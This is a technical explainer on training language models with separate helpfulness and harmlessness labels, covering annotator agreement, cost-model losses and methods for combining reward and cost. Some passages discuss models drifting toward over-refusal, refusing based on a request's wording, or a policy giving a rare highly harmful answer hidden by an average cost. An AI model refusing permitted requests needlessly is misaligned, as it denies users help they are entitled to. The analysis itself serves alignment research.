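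In Safe RLHF, separating the criteria raised agreement by 7.35 points for helpfulness and 4.88 for harmlessness. That is a real improvement, given that agreement on the overall label was 11.65 points above chance, but annotators still disagreed on about a third of pairs. Dai and colleagues give no margin of error.

The BeaverTails rankings were no more consistent than Safe RLHF's overall label. Agreement on the separate rankings differed by about six points between the two projects, even though they used the same labelling procedure and started from the same language model. That is roughly as much as separation raised agreement within Safe RLHF, so other factors can affect agreement about as much as separation does. Separation may still have improved agreement in BeaverTails, since nobody measured agreement on overall labels for its responses.

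One of those reasons is the material being labelled. Ji and colleagues gave 140 provocative prompts to four chatbots, then had their annotators, GPT-4 and a classifier trained on their data each mark every response as safe or unsafe. These judges disagreed much more about responses from the two chatbots with little safety training than about those from the two safer ones, although the judges and prompts were the same. A team can therefore appear to become more reliable only because the model it is labelling has become safer.

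Agreement rates also depend on the rules for discarding pairs. In the PKU-SafeRLHF project, Ji and colleagues told annotators to withdraw pairs that depended purely on taste, required expert knowledge or contained nearly identical responses. Dropping such pairs is sensible, but it raises agreement without improving anyone's judgement. The project's published agreement rates range from 82.3% to 88.2%, well above those for any ranking in the table. However, they measure agreement between people in different roles, such as crowdworkers and researchers (83.8%), and don't separate safety labels from rankings. The crowdworkers had also read GPT-4's recommended labels before choosing their own.

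Annotators can agree often even on overall labels when most prompts are ordinary requests. OpenAI's contractors, who worked mostly on such prompts, agreed about 73% of the time, more often than annotators did on any ranking in the table. For these reasons, only the comparison within Safe RLHF is useful evidence about the effect of separating the labels.

### Why the safety label is steadier than the rankings

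BeaverTails annotators agreed by far the most on the yes-or-no safety label, partly because they can reach the same label for different reasons. One may mark the shoplifting instructions as theft and another as abetting crime, but both will call the response unsafe. Agreeing on the exact category is harder. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF distinguished safe from unsafe responses 93% of the time but identified the exact set of harm categories only 71.3% of the time. They attribute its errors partly to overlapping categories and biases in the human labels.

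Rankings also require annotators to choose between responses that may differ little. An annotator can easily see that two sets of shoplifting instructions are both unsafe, but may have no firm view on which is worse.

BeaverTails' rules suggest that such choices were very unreliable. Safe responses must rank above unsafe ones, so two annotators who follow this rule and use the same safety labels must agree on every pair with one safe and one unsafe response. If these mixed pairs made up a fifth of the comparisons, an overall agreement rate of 60.91% would mean that annotators agreed on only 51% of the other pairs, which is little better than guessing. Mixed pairs may well have been more common, since 45% of the responses were labelled safe.

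There are two likely explanations for the disagreement in the rankings. Annotators may have had almost no shared view of which of two harmful responses, or two harmless ones, was worse. Or each may have ranked by their own safety labels, in which case part of the disagreement came from those labels. Two annotators disagreed about the label on 18% of single responses, so they would differ on at least one label in about a third of pairs.

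### How the criteria leak back into each other

Agreement between annotators cannot show whether they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. If every annotator ranked the shoplifting instructions as unhelpful because they disapproved of theft, they would agree perfectly on helpfulness, but both sets of labels would record harmlessness. Dai and colleagues found early on that people struggled with "artificially decoupled" criteria, so annotators probably mixed the two to some extent, and the written guides add to the problem.

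In BeaverTails, the harmlessness ranking rewards some of the qualities that make a response useful. A reply that offers guidance can rank above a flat refusal on harmlessness because it contains more advice and facts, so a reward model trained on these labels may learn to favour informative replies. Developers may want this because it discourages bare refusals, but the label then measures more than how far a response avoids harm.

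Leakage in the other direction, from safety into helpfulness, is easier to find in PKU-SafeRLHF. The guide tells annotators to judge safety independently of accuracy, information and instruction following. In one of its examples, a user asks how to capture a Florida panther. One response describes using tranquillisers, and the other warns that the species is legally protected and suggests supporting conservation. The guide treats the warning as correct because its facts about the panther are right, even though the warning doesn't explain how to capture one. Accuracy comes first in the helpfulness ranking, so an annotator who followed this example would mark many lawful redirections as more helpful than responses that give the requested help.

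In the bribery example described earlier, annotators preferred the lawful reply on both criteria, which fits the same pattern. The example isn't conclusive, because the bribery plan was also poor. It proposed having the official sign a non-disclosure agreement, and an annotator could reasonably have doubted that this would leave no evidence.

In psychology, a halo effect occurs when an impression of one quality influences judgements of others. The two-stage procedure could produce one, because annotators see each response's safety label while they rank helpfulness. However, Ji and colleagues found no significant correlation between the safety labels and the helpfulness scores from their trained reward model, which counts against a strong halo effect.

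But the lack of correlation could also result from two opposing effects. Most BeaverTails prompts ask for something harmful, so under a strict definition of helpfulness, unsafe responses should often score higher because they do what the user asked. A halo effect that lowered their scores could cancel this out. The measurement also compares scores across different prompts, but the reward model learned only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

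Correlations between harm categories are also hard to interpret. In BeaverTails, the correlation between labels for hate speech and discrimination is 0.408. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the correlation between economic crime and white-collar crime is 0.55. Annotators may be letting one judgement influence the other, but many responses belong in both categories. The bribery plan, for example, is both an economic and a white-collar crime.

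A better test would have one group of annotators rank responses for helpfulness with the safety labels visible and another group rank the same responses with the labels hidden. If the unsafe responses ranked lower when the labels were visible, the difference would measure the labels' halo effect. The comparison would not detect any disapproval that annotators feel without being told that a response is unsafe. A developer could check for that by including harmful requests where the more complete answer is obvious and counting how often annotators rank it second.

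### Errors that neither ranking catches

Conversely, a quality can be missing from every label. In BeaverTails, most factual errors affect neither ranking. The guide lists honesty or correctness as one of three standards for language models, but then states, "However, we do not consider Honesty!"

Suppose the guided reply to the shoplifter names a food bank that closed years ago. The mistake is unlikely to count as harmful under the guide, so the reply would still be labelled safe, and its helpfulness rank wouldn't fall either. Both rankings would probably favour it over a second reply that truthfully says local charities may be able to help but names none. This is because the guide settles close calls on helpfulness in favour of the more persuasive, specific and credible response, and close calls on harmlessness partly in favour of the one that gives more advice.

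The separate labels leave out correctness because of how the researchers defined the criteria. An overall label could have the same gap if its instructions also left out correctness. But two separate scores can make the omission harder to notice, because a response that does well on both appears to be good in every respect.

PKU-SafeRLHF closes much of the gap by putting accuracy first in the helpfulness ranking. Ji and colleagues also had annotators look up factual claims, such as the legal status of an endangered animal. However, annotators discarded a pair if both responses were wrong, and they withdrew questions that required expert knowledge of coding, finance or physics. The labels therefore cover few of the cases where readers are least able to spot an error. The ranking also combines accuracy with relevance and brevity, so a developer can't tell whether a response lost because it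 was false or too long.

### Disagreement about harm alone

Separate labels remove the need to weigh help against harm, but they still depend on each annotator having a stable view of harm to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether annotators do, drawing on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

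To look for inconsistent scoring in AI training data, the researchers searched two datasets for similar items that the same person had scored. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted two scores for similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By that measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs of scores in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure is probably too high, because four of its seven prompt pairs differed in meaning and annotators had good reason to score them differently.

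Each of the other three pairs was the same request in different words. For these pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same prompt and response. They classified 25 as answers with no real preference behind them, including one in which a person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the person's opinion seemed to depend on which consideration came to mind, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. The researchers chose only cases with inconsistent scores, so these counts don't show how often people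 in general answer without a preference.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistent ratings had been random noise around the same average, removing them would not have shifted the ratings in one direction.

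Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 13-point figure in their abstract as the shift caused by removing inconsistent annotators, but in their results section they present it as the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The gap also doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates almost every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so a habit of giving high scores could produce both the consistency and the severity. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, because any change in the panel can tip a close vote. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological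 traits were weak predictors of who was inconsistent, so a developer could not easily screen for inconsistency when recruiting.

PluriHarms annotators rated prompts without any response and used a 100-point scale, so these error rates don't transfer directly to BeaverTails, where annotators work through a checklist and compare responses. The study does show that the same person can answer the same question differently, even when it asks only about harm. Developers could check their own data by showing annotators a small share of pairs twice, in a different order. This would not reveal leakage, because an annotator who always treats lawful advice as more helpful will give the same answer both times.

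### Whose standard the annotators apply

Whether disagreement about harm is a fault depends on what annotators are supposed to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the first, extension, annotators apply the developer's own standard to cases the developer has no time to judge. In the second, evidence, they help establish something independent of the developer, either a fact or what a community believes. In the third, authority, they help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects.

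How to check the labels depends on the annotators' role. If annotators are extending the developer's standard, the developer can compare their labels with its own and correct them when they differ. If they are reporting facts, agreement among them is a reasonable sign of accuracy. But if they represent a community whose members disagree, high agreement may only mean that the developer has chosen people who think alike. The same applies if they are exercising authority, since a representative group need not be unanimous.

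Coyne considers the objection that an annotator who says which response is more harmful is reporting a belief and therefore giving evidence. Coyne replies that many cases are so open-ended that no independent answer exists, and choosing one is closer to settling a dispute. Whether a medicine dose is correct is a factual question, but Coyne thinks people with the standing to decide should determine whether a chatbot takes a position on a political controversy. Annotators gain that standing only if the developer selects them at random or makes them representative of the public, and agrees to be guided by their decisions.

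The Peking University projects fit the extension model closely. In BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, candidate annotators and finished batches both had to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers' final check required more than 85% consistency with their own standards. The projects' agreement rates therefore measure how well annotators learned one research group's standard. Teaching annotators one standard is a legitimate aim, and Coyne notes that it has the advantage of keeping responsibility for the result with the developer.

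It also limits what the labels can represent. The BeaverTails team had about 70 full-time workers with a college-level education and good English. They earned $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, which the researchers compared with Beijing's minimum wage of $3.55. The PKU-SafeRLHF team had 28 full-time annotators on similar pay. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the BeaverTails workers' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the preferences in the data, and they planned to recruit more widely through online platforms. Recruiting more widely would achieve little if every newcomer still had to pass the same test. One part of the process would then undermine the purpose of another, which Coyne calls "self-defeat".

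The choice of standard matters most for the contested categories of harm. In BeaverTails, the category for controversial topics and politics covers opinions on the US president, the Chinese government, singers and eating dog meat. A strong opinion on any of these counts as unsafe, and a safe response presents both sides. The violence category includes encouraging users to take part in demonstrations. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues list expressing support for overthrowing the government, even without any action, as a moderate threat to national security.

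Many people would consider a lawful demonstration ordinary political activity and see no harm in helping to organise one. Annotators who follow the BeaverTails guide could still agree almost perfectly that a response encouraging one is unsafe. A more varied group giving its own views would probably agree less often, so a developer who measured quality by agreement would prefer the less varied team.

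Dai and colleagues separate helpfulness from harmlessness to spare annotators a trade-off. Coyne recommends dividing annotation further, so that each question goes to people suited to answer it: specialists for medical accuracy, a sample of the community for offensiveness, and a representative panel for political controversy. A single harmlessness ranking by one team combines all three judgements.

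## Turning separate labels into a reward model and a cost model

To turn Safe RLHF's separate labels into scores, Dai and colleagues arranged them into two training sets that cover the same pairs of responses. The helpfulness set marks the more helpful response in each pair. The harmlessness set marks the more harmful one and adds each response's safety label, written as +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless.

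The reward model and the cost model were each trained on one set of labels. Both started from Meta's LLaMA-7B but shared no parameters after that. Given a prompt and a response, the reward model returns a helpfulness score and the cost model returns a harmfulness score.

The reward model uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of each score, which keeps scores near zero. A reward of zero still has no particular meaning, because nobody asked annotators where a response becomes helpful enough.

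### Fixing the point where harm begins

The cost model predicts which of two responses is more harmful, so the more harmful response is the "winner" and a high score is bad. Let C(w) be the cost of the more harmful response, C(l) the cost of the other, and s(w) and s(l) their safety labels. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(C(w) − C(l)) − log sigmoid(s(w) × C(w)) − log sigmoid(s(l) × C(l)).

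The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other two are sign losses, which are small when a harmful response has a cost well above zero and a harmless one has a cost well below zero.

Suppose the cost model gives the shoplifting instructions a cost of 2 and the guided reply a cost of −1. The table shows the loss for this pair and what happens if both costs rise by 3.

| Part of the loss | Costs of 2 and −1 | Costs of 5 and 2 |
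|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Sign loss for the instructions | 0.127 | 0.007 |
| Sign loss for the guided reply | 0.313 | 2.127 |
| Total | 0.489 | 2.182 |

The two costs differ by 3 in both columns, so the ranking loss is the same. A model trained on rankings alone could therefore learn either pair of costs. But the second pair puts the harmless guided reply on the harmful side of zero, and only the sign loss for that reply penalises the error.

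The sign losses also make costs comparable between prompts. Annotators rank only responses to the same prompt, so the rankings alone would allow every response about theft to score three points higher than every response about bribery. The safety labels give both groups the same zero point.

Dai and colleagues show that the whole loss still follows the Bradley-Terry model. They imagine a response exactly on the boundary between harmless and harmful and give it a cost of zero. A real response with cost C is then more harmful than the imaginary one with probability sigmoid(C − 0), or sigmoid(C). A "harmful" label counts as a win over the imaginary response and a "harmless" label as a loss to it, which gives the two sign losses. At a cost of 2, the instructions have an 88% chance of a "harmful" label, while the guided reply, at −1, has a 27% chance. Nobody has to write the borderline response,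 since only its cost enters the formula.

When one response is harmful and the other harmless, all three terms are compatible, because the annotation rules never rank a harmful response as safer than a harmless one. When both responses are harmless, two of the terms conflict. The flat refusal is ranked as more harmful than the guided reply, so the ranking loss pushes the refusal's cost up while its sign loss pushes it down.

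Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) that the upward push can prevail. In their example, the safer of two harmless responses has its cost fixed at −0.9. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and they calculate that the other harmless response ends up with a cost of about 0.1, when it should be below zero.

That calculation counts each safety label once per response, whereas Dai and colleagues' loss adds both sign losses again for every pair. A response that appears in more comparisons therefore gets more sign losses. With equal numbers of comparisons and sign losses, the second response in the example settles at −0.45, and adding more responses does not change that. The problem would return if a developer halved the weight of the sign losses.

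A second calculation in the same paper treats the harmless response as the winner, which reverses the convention. This gives a loss of 12.2 even though the cost model scored both responses correctly. With the harmful response as the winner, the same scores give a loss of about 0.44.

### How well the models predict the labels

Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models in each of their three rounds. They also trained a unified pair on a balanced sample from all three rounds, which they used only to evaluate finished policies. The table shows accuracy on test data. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the model ranks the same way as the annotator, and safety accuracy is the share of responses whose cost falls on the correct side of zero.

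| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safety | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The models' modest ranking accuracy may be close to the highest the labels allow. Two annotators agreed on helpfulness 69% of the time in the first round. If annotators choose independently and are equally likely to pick the right response on every pair, this agreement rate implies that each is right about 81% of the time. Even a perfect model would then match an annotator's choice only 81% of the time. The same calculation for harmlessness gives about 79%. The first-round models were within five percentage points of these limits, so a larger network trained on the same labels might gain little.

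Safety accuracy fell by 11 points after the first round. Dai and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the test data changed in ways that probably made the task harder. The later rounds included prompts from the researchers' attacks and responses from newer policies, which had learned to refuse but sometimes did so badly. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the policy from the first round said it could not answer, recommended a small concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun, and then declined again. A cost model that had learned to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety would wrongly label this response safe, even though it would do well on Alpaca's answers.

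The first-round figure of 95.62% may also be unusually high. In the larger version of BeaverTails, two annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. By the same rough calculation, a perfect model would match one annotator's label about 90% of the time, so the higher first-round figure suggests easier responses or more consistent labels. The later figures of about 85% are probably a better guide to how a cost model performs on new material.

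The unified models' errors matter beyond this project because other researchers use them as judges. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) scored several training methods, including BFPO and Reward Soup, with both the unified models and GPT-4o. For policies based on Mistral-7B, the unified reward model scored BFPO as clearly more helpful than Reward Soup (0.45 versus −1.81), while GPT-4o scored Reward Soup slightly higher (4.90 versus 4.73).

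### Whether the ranking improves on a classifier

If the cost model is mainly needed to separate harmless from harmful responses, a developer could drop the harmlessness ranking and train a classifier on safety judgements alone. Ji and colleagues tested this in the BeaverTails project by replacing the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and using either the highest or the average of the 14 probabilities as the cost. They kept the rest of the training method the same. They then used GPT-4 to compare each policy's responses with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B.

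| Cost signal | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Classifiers, highest probability | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Classifiers, average probability | 69.43% | 59.07% |

Averaging the category scores performs worst because it understates severe harm confined to one category. If the shoplifting instructions score 0.98 for theft and zero in every other category, their average is only 0.07, so they count as less harmful than a vague reply that scores 0.2 in every category. Ji and colleagues note that a response flagged in several categories is not necessarily worse than one flagged in a single category.

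Taking the highest probability avoids that error but still loses information. A confident classifier, like the safety labels it is trained on, barely separates shoplifting tips from a plan for a massacre, so the policy gains little by moving from the plan to the tips. A cost model can give the tips a cost of 1 and the plan a cost of 6. It can also give the guided reply a lower cost than the flat refusal, although both are harmless.

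The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking, because a single cost model also replaced 14 classifiers. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues instead used the raw output of a safety classifier, before its conversion to a probability. Unlike a probability, the raw output can keep rising as responses get worse, but the policy still improved much less on harmlessness than with the cost model. This suggests that the ranking adds useful information, and that the cost model's advantage isn't only due to the limited range of a probability.

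Pandit and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about classifiers. They trained one on 2,500 responses with human safety labels, including harmless responses that contain alarming words. They then scored 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy with both their classifier and Safe RLHF's cost model. The classifier marked 786 as harmless, and human experts agreed on 714. The cost model marked only 94 as harmless, and the experts agreed on 86. About 91% of each model's harmless labels were correct, but the cost model missed at least 628 harmless responses.

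In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says this is unrealistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model gave the response 0.80, which counts as harmful, while the classifier gave it 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as harmless. They conclude that the cost model reacts to keywords instead of meaning.

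Keywords may not be the whole explanation. On the policy's responses to XSTest, the cost model scored 0.07 and the classifier 0.91, while random guessing would score about 0.5. A result so far below chance suggests that the cost model's costs were shifted upwards on this material, like the costs of 5 and 2 in the earlier example. A model with shifted costs can still rank responses correctly, but these tests do not measure ranking. The classifier also started from Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained for safety, while the cost model started from the original LLaMA-7B.

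The two results are therefore compatible. Ji and colleagues measured which signal trains a better policy, and the ranking appears to help with that. Pandit and colleagues measured how well each model separates harmless from harmful responses, which depends on where zero falls. Pandit and colleagues' policy did beat Safe RLHF's in human comparisons, with a win rate of 59% on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. But they had changed both the training rule and the cost model, and they left separating the two effects to future work.

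A developer who keeps Safe RLHF's cost model could label a few hundred responses to each new kind of prompt as harmless or harmful, then check whether a cost of zero still separates the two groups. If the costs are all too high or all too low, subtracting a constant corrects them without retraining. If the model is reacting to keywords, subtracting a constant won't help, and the model needs new training examples like those Pandit and colleagues collected.

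### Other ways to produce two scores

Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, also used two separate networks, but both were reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and a high score was good on each. Dai and colleagues object that this approach requires developers to set the weights between the scores by hand. A safety reward model trained only on comparisons would also lack a natural boundary between safe and unsafe.

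Written-rule graders, such as the rule-based reward models that OpenAI used for GPT-4, use a rubric to separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. The grader sorts each response into a category, such as a suitable refusal or disallowed content, and the developer decides how many points each category earns. The scores are coarse, so if the rubric has only one category for suitable refusals, a flat refusal and one that offers guidance may earn the same points.

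A third design uses one network with several output heads. A head is a small final layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score, so one head can score helpfulness and another harmlessness. This takes much less compute than Safe RLHF's design because each response passes through one network instead of two separate scoring models, each as large as the policy.

Extra heads add little computation, so developers can divide the criteria further. *ENCORE* (2025) describes a network with heads for separate safety rules and a weighting scheme that favours the more reliable rules. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes ArmoRM, which first learns to score several objectives, then trains an extra layer to combine the scores while the rest of the network stays fixed.

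### Separate networks or separate heads

Using separate heads only partly separates helpfulness from harmlessness. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a network with one head per objective, in which each head learns only from its own labels but the shared layers receive the sum of the updates from all the labels. If helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same neurons, as Tanwar and Atanasova found in models with a single score, separate heads leave that competition in place. However, the shared layers learn from both sets of labels, which may help when labels are scarce.

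Recent experiments favour sharing. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs built on the same seven-billion-parameter model for images and text. GPT-4o supplied helpfulness scores, harmlessness scores and weights for how much each criterion should count for a given request. The first design had one head for an overall score. The second trained a head for each criterion, froze both, and then trained a small network to combine their outputs. The third trained everything together. The table shows how often each design picked the right response when the labelled scores differed by at least two points.

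| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | – | – | 79.1% |
| Heads first, combination later | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Everything trained together | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Joint training improved harmlessness accuracy by almost five points and the combined score by much more. But both designs with criterion heads use a shared network, so the result shows an advantage over training in stages but doesn't show one over two independent networks. The accuracies are much higher than those Dai and colleagues reported, partly because the comparison leaves out close pairs.

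*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared training two heads on a shared network with training a separate network for each task. One head learned overall preferences from pairwise comparisons, and the other learned scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. The paper tested both approaches on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. With Mistral-7B as the starting model and the smaller of two training sets, the attribute head scored 79.9 when trained jointly, and a separate attribute network scored 66.0. With the smaller Gemma-2B and the same data, the preference head scored 71.0 when trained jointly, and a separate preference network scored 64.2.

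They also used the combined scores of two separate networks to choose the best of several responses. The pair did worse than the preference network alone, because the weaker attribute network made the combined score less reliable. The jointly trained model did better than both. A developer with many helpfulness labels and few harmlessness labels might face a similar problem with separate networks.

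However, the attributes did not include harmlessness, and the joint model was trained on two datasets while each separate network was trained on one. The researchers also prove that joint training reduces error in both heads, but the proof assumes that attribute scores generally rise with overall preference. That assumption is reasonable for correctness, but much less so for helpfulness and harmlessness on requests like the shoplifter's, where the most helpful response is also the most harmful.

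Shared heads look like the better choice for ordinary requests, since they need less compute and can learn from more data. The case for them is weaker on the requests that made separate labels necessary, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. BeaverTails would allow a more direct comparison, because every pair has both labels. Developers could train two separate networks and one two-headed network on the same pairs, then compare their accuracy on only the pairs where the two labels conflict.

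## Training a model on two scores

An annotator who gives an overall label decides, pair by pair, how much harm to accept for a useful answer. With separate labels, the developer makes that decision during training by choosing a formula for combining the scores.

Suppose the reward and cost models give the three replies to the shoplifter these scores:

| Reply | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 3 | 5 |
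| Flat refusal | −1 | −4 |
| Guided reply | 1.5 | −5 |

The guided reply scores better than the flat refusal on both measures, so any reasonable formula ranks it higher. Whether it also ranks above the instructions can depend on the formula. The examples below leave out the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### Fixed weighting

The simplest rule subtracts the cost from the reward at a ratio that the developer sets before training:

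score = R − νC.

| Reply | ν = 0.1 | ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 2.5 | −2 |
| Flat refusal | −0.6 | 3 |
| Guided reply | 2 | 6.5 |

The instructions score higher at the low weight, and the guided reply scores higher at the high one. The order changes at ν = 0.15, but the developer cannot work out this value from the labels alone, because it depends on the scales of two models trained on different labels. If every cost were twice as large, the order would change at 0.075. Dai and colleagues, who call this rule reward shaping, tested it with seven weights between 0.01 and 100 as a comparison for their own method.

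A fixed weight also keeps rewarding extra harmlessness once a response is harmless. At ν = 1, a reply with a reward of −5 and a cost of −12, which might be a long lecture on theft that doesn't help the user, scores 7 and beats the guided reply. A policy that learns to produce such replies will drift towards over-refusal. Lowering the weight to prevent this also lowers the penalty on every harmful response, because the same weight applies to all prompts.

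### Switching and multiplying

Meta's researchers avoided a weighted sum by using only one score at a time. The rule in *Llama 2* (2023) is:

score = safety score, if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15;

score = helpfulness score, otherwise.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The researchers tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. After choosing which score to use, they converted it back to an unbounded scale and standardised it, which made training more stable and kept the score in proportion to the drift penalty.

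OpenAI multiplies the scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that the company used for GPT-5, with the reward

score = helpfulness × safety,

where both factors again run from 0 to 1.

The table applies these two rules to the shoplifter example. It converts the invented scores to sigmoid(R) for helpfulness and sigmoid(−C) for safety. It shows Meta's scores before the final conversion, which does not change their order.

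| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Switch, tagged prompt | Switch, untagged prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Flat refusal | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.269 | 0.264 |
| Guided reply | 0.818 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.818 | 0.812 |

The guided reply always scores highest, but on the tagged prompt it scores only slightly above the flat refusal, because helpfulness does not count there. If the safety model scored flat refusals slightly above guided replies, the policy would learn to give flat refusals on all tagged prompts.

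On untagged prompts, the threshold determines whether a response receives its safety score or its helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold of 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low. Without a tag, the other 45% would receive their full helpfulness score, as if they were harmless. In the converted scores, 0.15 corresponds to a cost of about 1.7, so a mildly harmful answer with a cost of 1 would be scored only on helpfulness.

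Multiplying the two scores uses both for every response. Yuan and colleagues' safety score measures compliance with OpenAI's written content policy. It is 1 for full compliance, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. A response with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is.

Above zero, extra help can still make up for some harm. A response that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety earns 0.6, which beats a fully compliant response with a helpfulness of 0.5. Taking logarithms makes the trade-off clearer:

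log(score) = log(helpfulness) + log(safety).

The product therefore ranks responses the same way as an equally weighted sum of the two scores' logarithms. The developer can still shift the balance by changing how borderline cases are graded. For example, if the grader gave the first response 0.4 for safety, the compliant response would score higher.

The helpfulness score also includes some of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. A response scores high if it does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by offering safe alternatives and explaining a refusal well. The guided reply can therefore score well without including any information on how to steal.

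OpenAI introduced this method because its earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the request alone. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the older model o3 calculated the current and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious. Under the new method, the reward depends on what the answer contains.

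In an experiment that changed only the safety training, the new method produced safer responses than refusal training on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe responses on openly malicious prompts. The experiment did not test other ways of combining the two scores, so it does not show whether multiplying them works better.

### A limit on average cost

Safe RLHF replaces the exchange rate with a limit. Dai and colleagues first state the goal as the highest possible reward with a cost of zero or less for every response. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for everything a model might write, they limit the average cost instead:

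maximise E[R], subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0.

E means the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and d is a safety margin. The margin was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the second and third, so the average cost in those two later rounds had to be −3 or lower.

To train under this limit, they use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as an adjustable penalty:

objective = E[R] − λ × (E[C] + d).

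Training alternates between two steps. The policy changes to raise the objective, and λ then rises if the average cost is above the limit or falls if it is below. At any moment the policy is learning from R − λC, which is the fixed-weighting formula with λ as the weight. The update is

ln(next λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (E[C] + d),

where α is a learning rate. The table starts from λ = 1 with α = 0.1.

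| Step | E[C] + d | ln(λ) after the step | λ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | +2 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.32 | 1.38 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.18 | 1.20 |

The penalty multiplier λ rises while the policy's average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under. At λ = 1.20, the guided reply scores about 7.5 and the instructions about −3. The instructions would score higher only if λ fell below 0.15. If the policy then started giving harmful answers, the average cost would rise and push λ back up.

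Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero, but it also makes λ slow to rise when it is small. An average 2 points over the limit raises λ by 22% when λ is 1, but only 0.2% when λ is 0.01. After a long period of low costs, the penalty could therefore take many steps to respond to a new kind of harmful answer. Dai and colleagues started λ at 1 or 0.5 and used learning rates of 0.01 and 0.04, so their multiplier changed more slowly than the one in the table.

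Dividing the combined training signal by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier on cost, keeps a large λ from making the policy's updates too large. Reward and cost each have half the influence at λ = 1, and cost has three-quarters at λ = 3. Splitting the drift penalty equally between the reward and the cost keeps its weight the same for any λ.

Under this method, the developer sets a limit on the average harmfulness score, and training adjusts the multiplier that weights harmfulness against helpfulness. Once the policy meets the limit, the multiplier falls, so training does less to make the policy more harmless at the expense of helpfulness.

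### What an average can hide

Suppose a policy gives ten responses. Nine have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of +20. The average is

(9 × (−3) + 20) / 10 = −0.7.

With d = 0 the policy passes, although one of its responses is extremely harmful. A margin of 3 would make it fail, but it would pass again if the cost of each of the nine harmless responses fell to −6, because the average would drop to −3.4 even with the harmful response unchanged.

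Limiting a model's average harm score can let needlessly restrictive answers to some prompts offset unsafe answers to others, so one model can show both kinds of failure. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In one experiment, they started with a model whose average harm score was already under the limit, though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make it safer.

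Their alternative, RePO, counts only costs above zero:

score = R − λ × max(C, 0).

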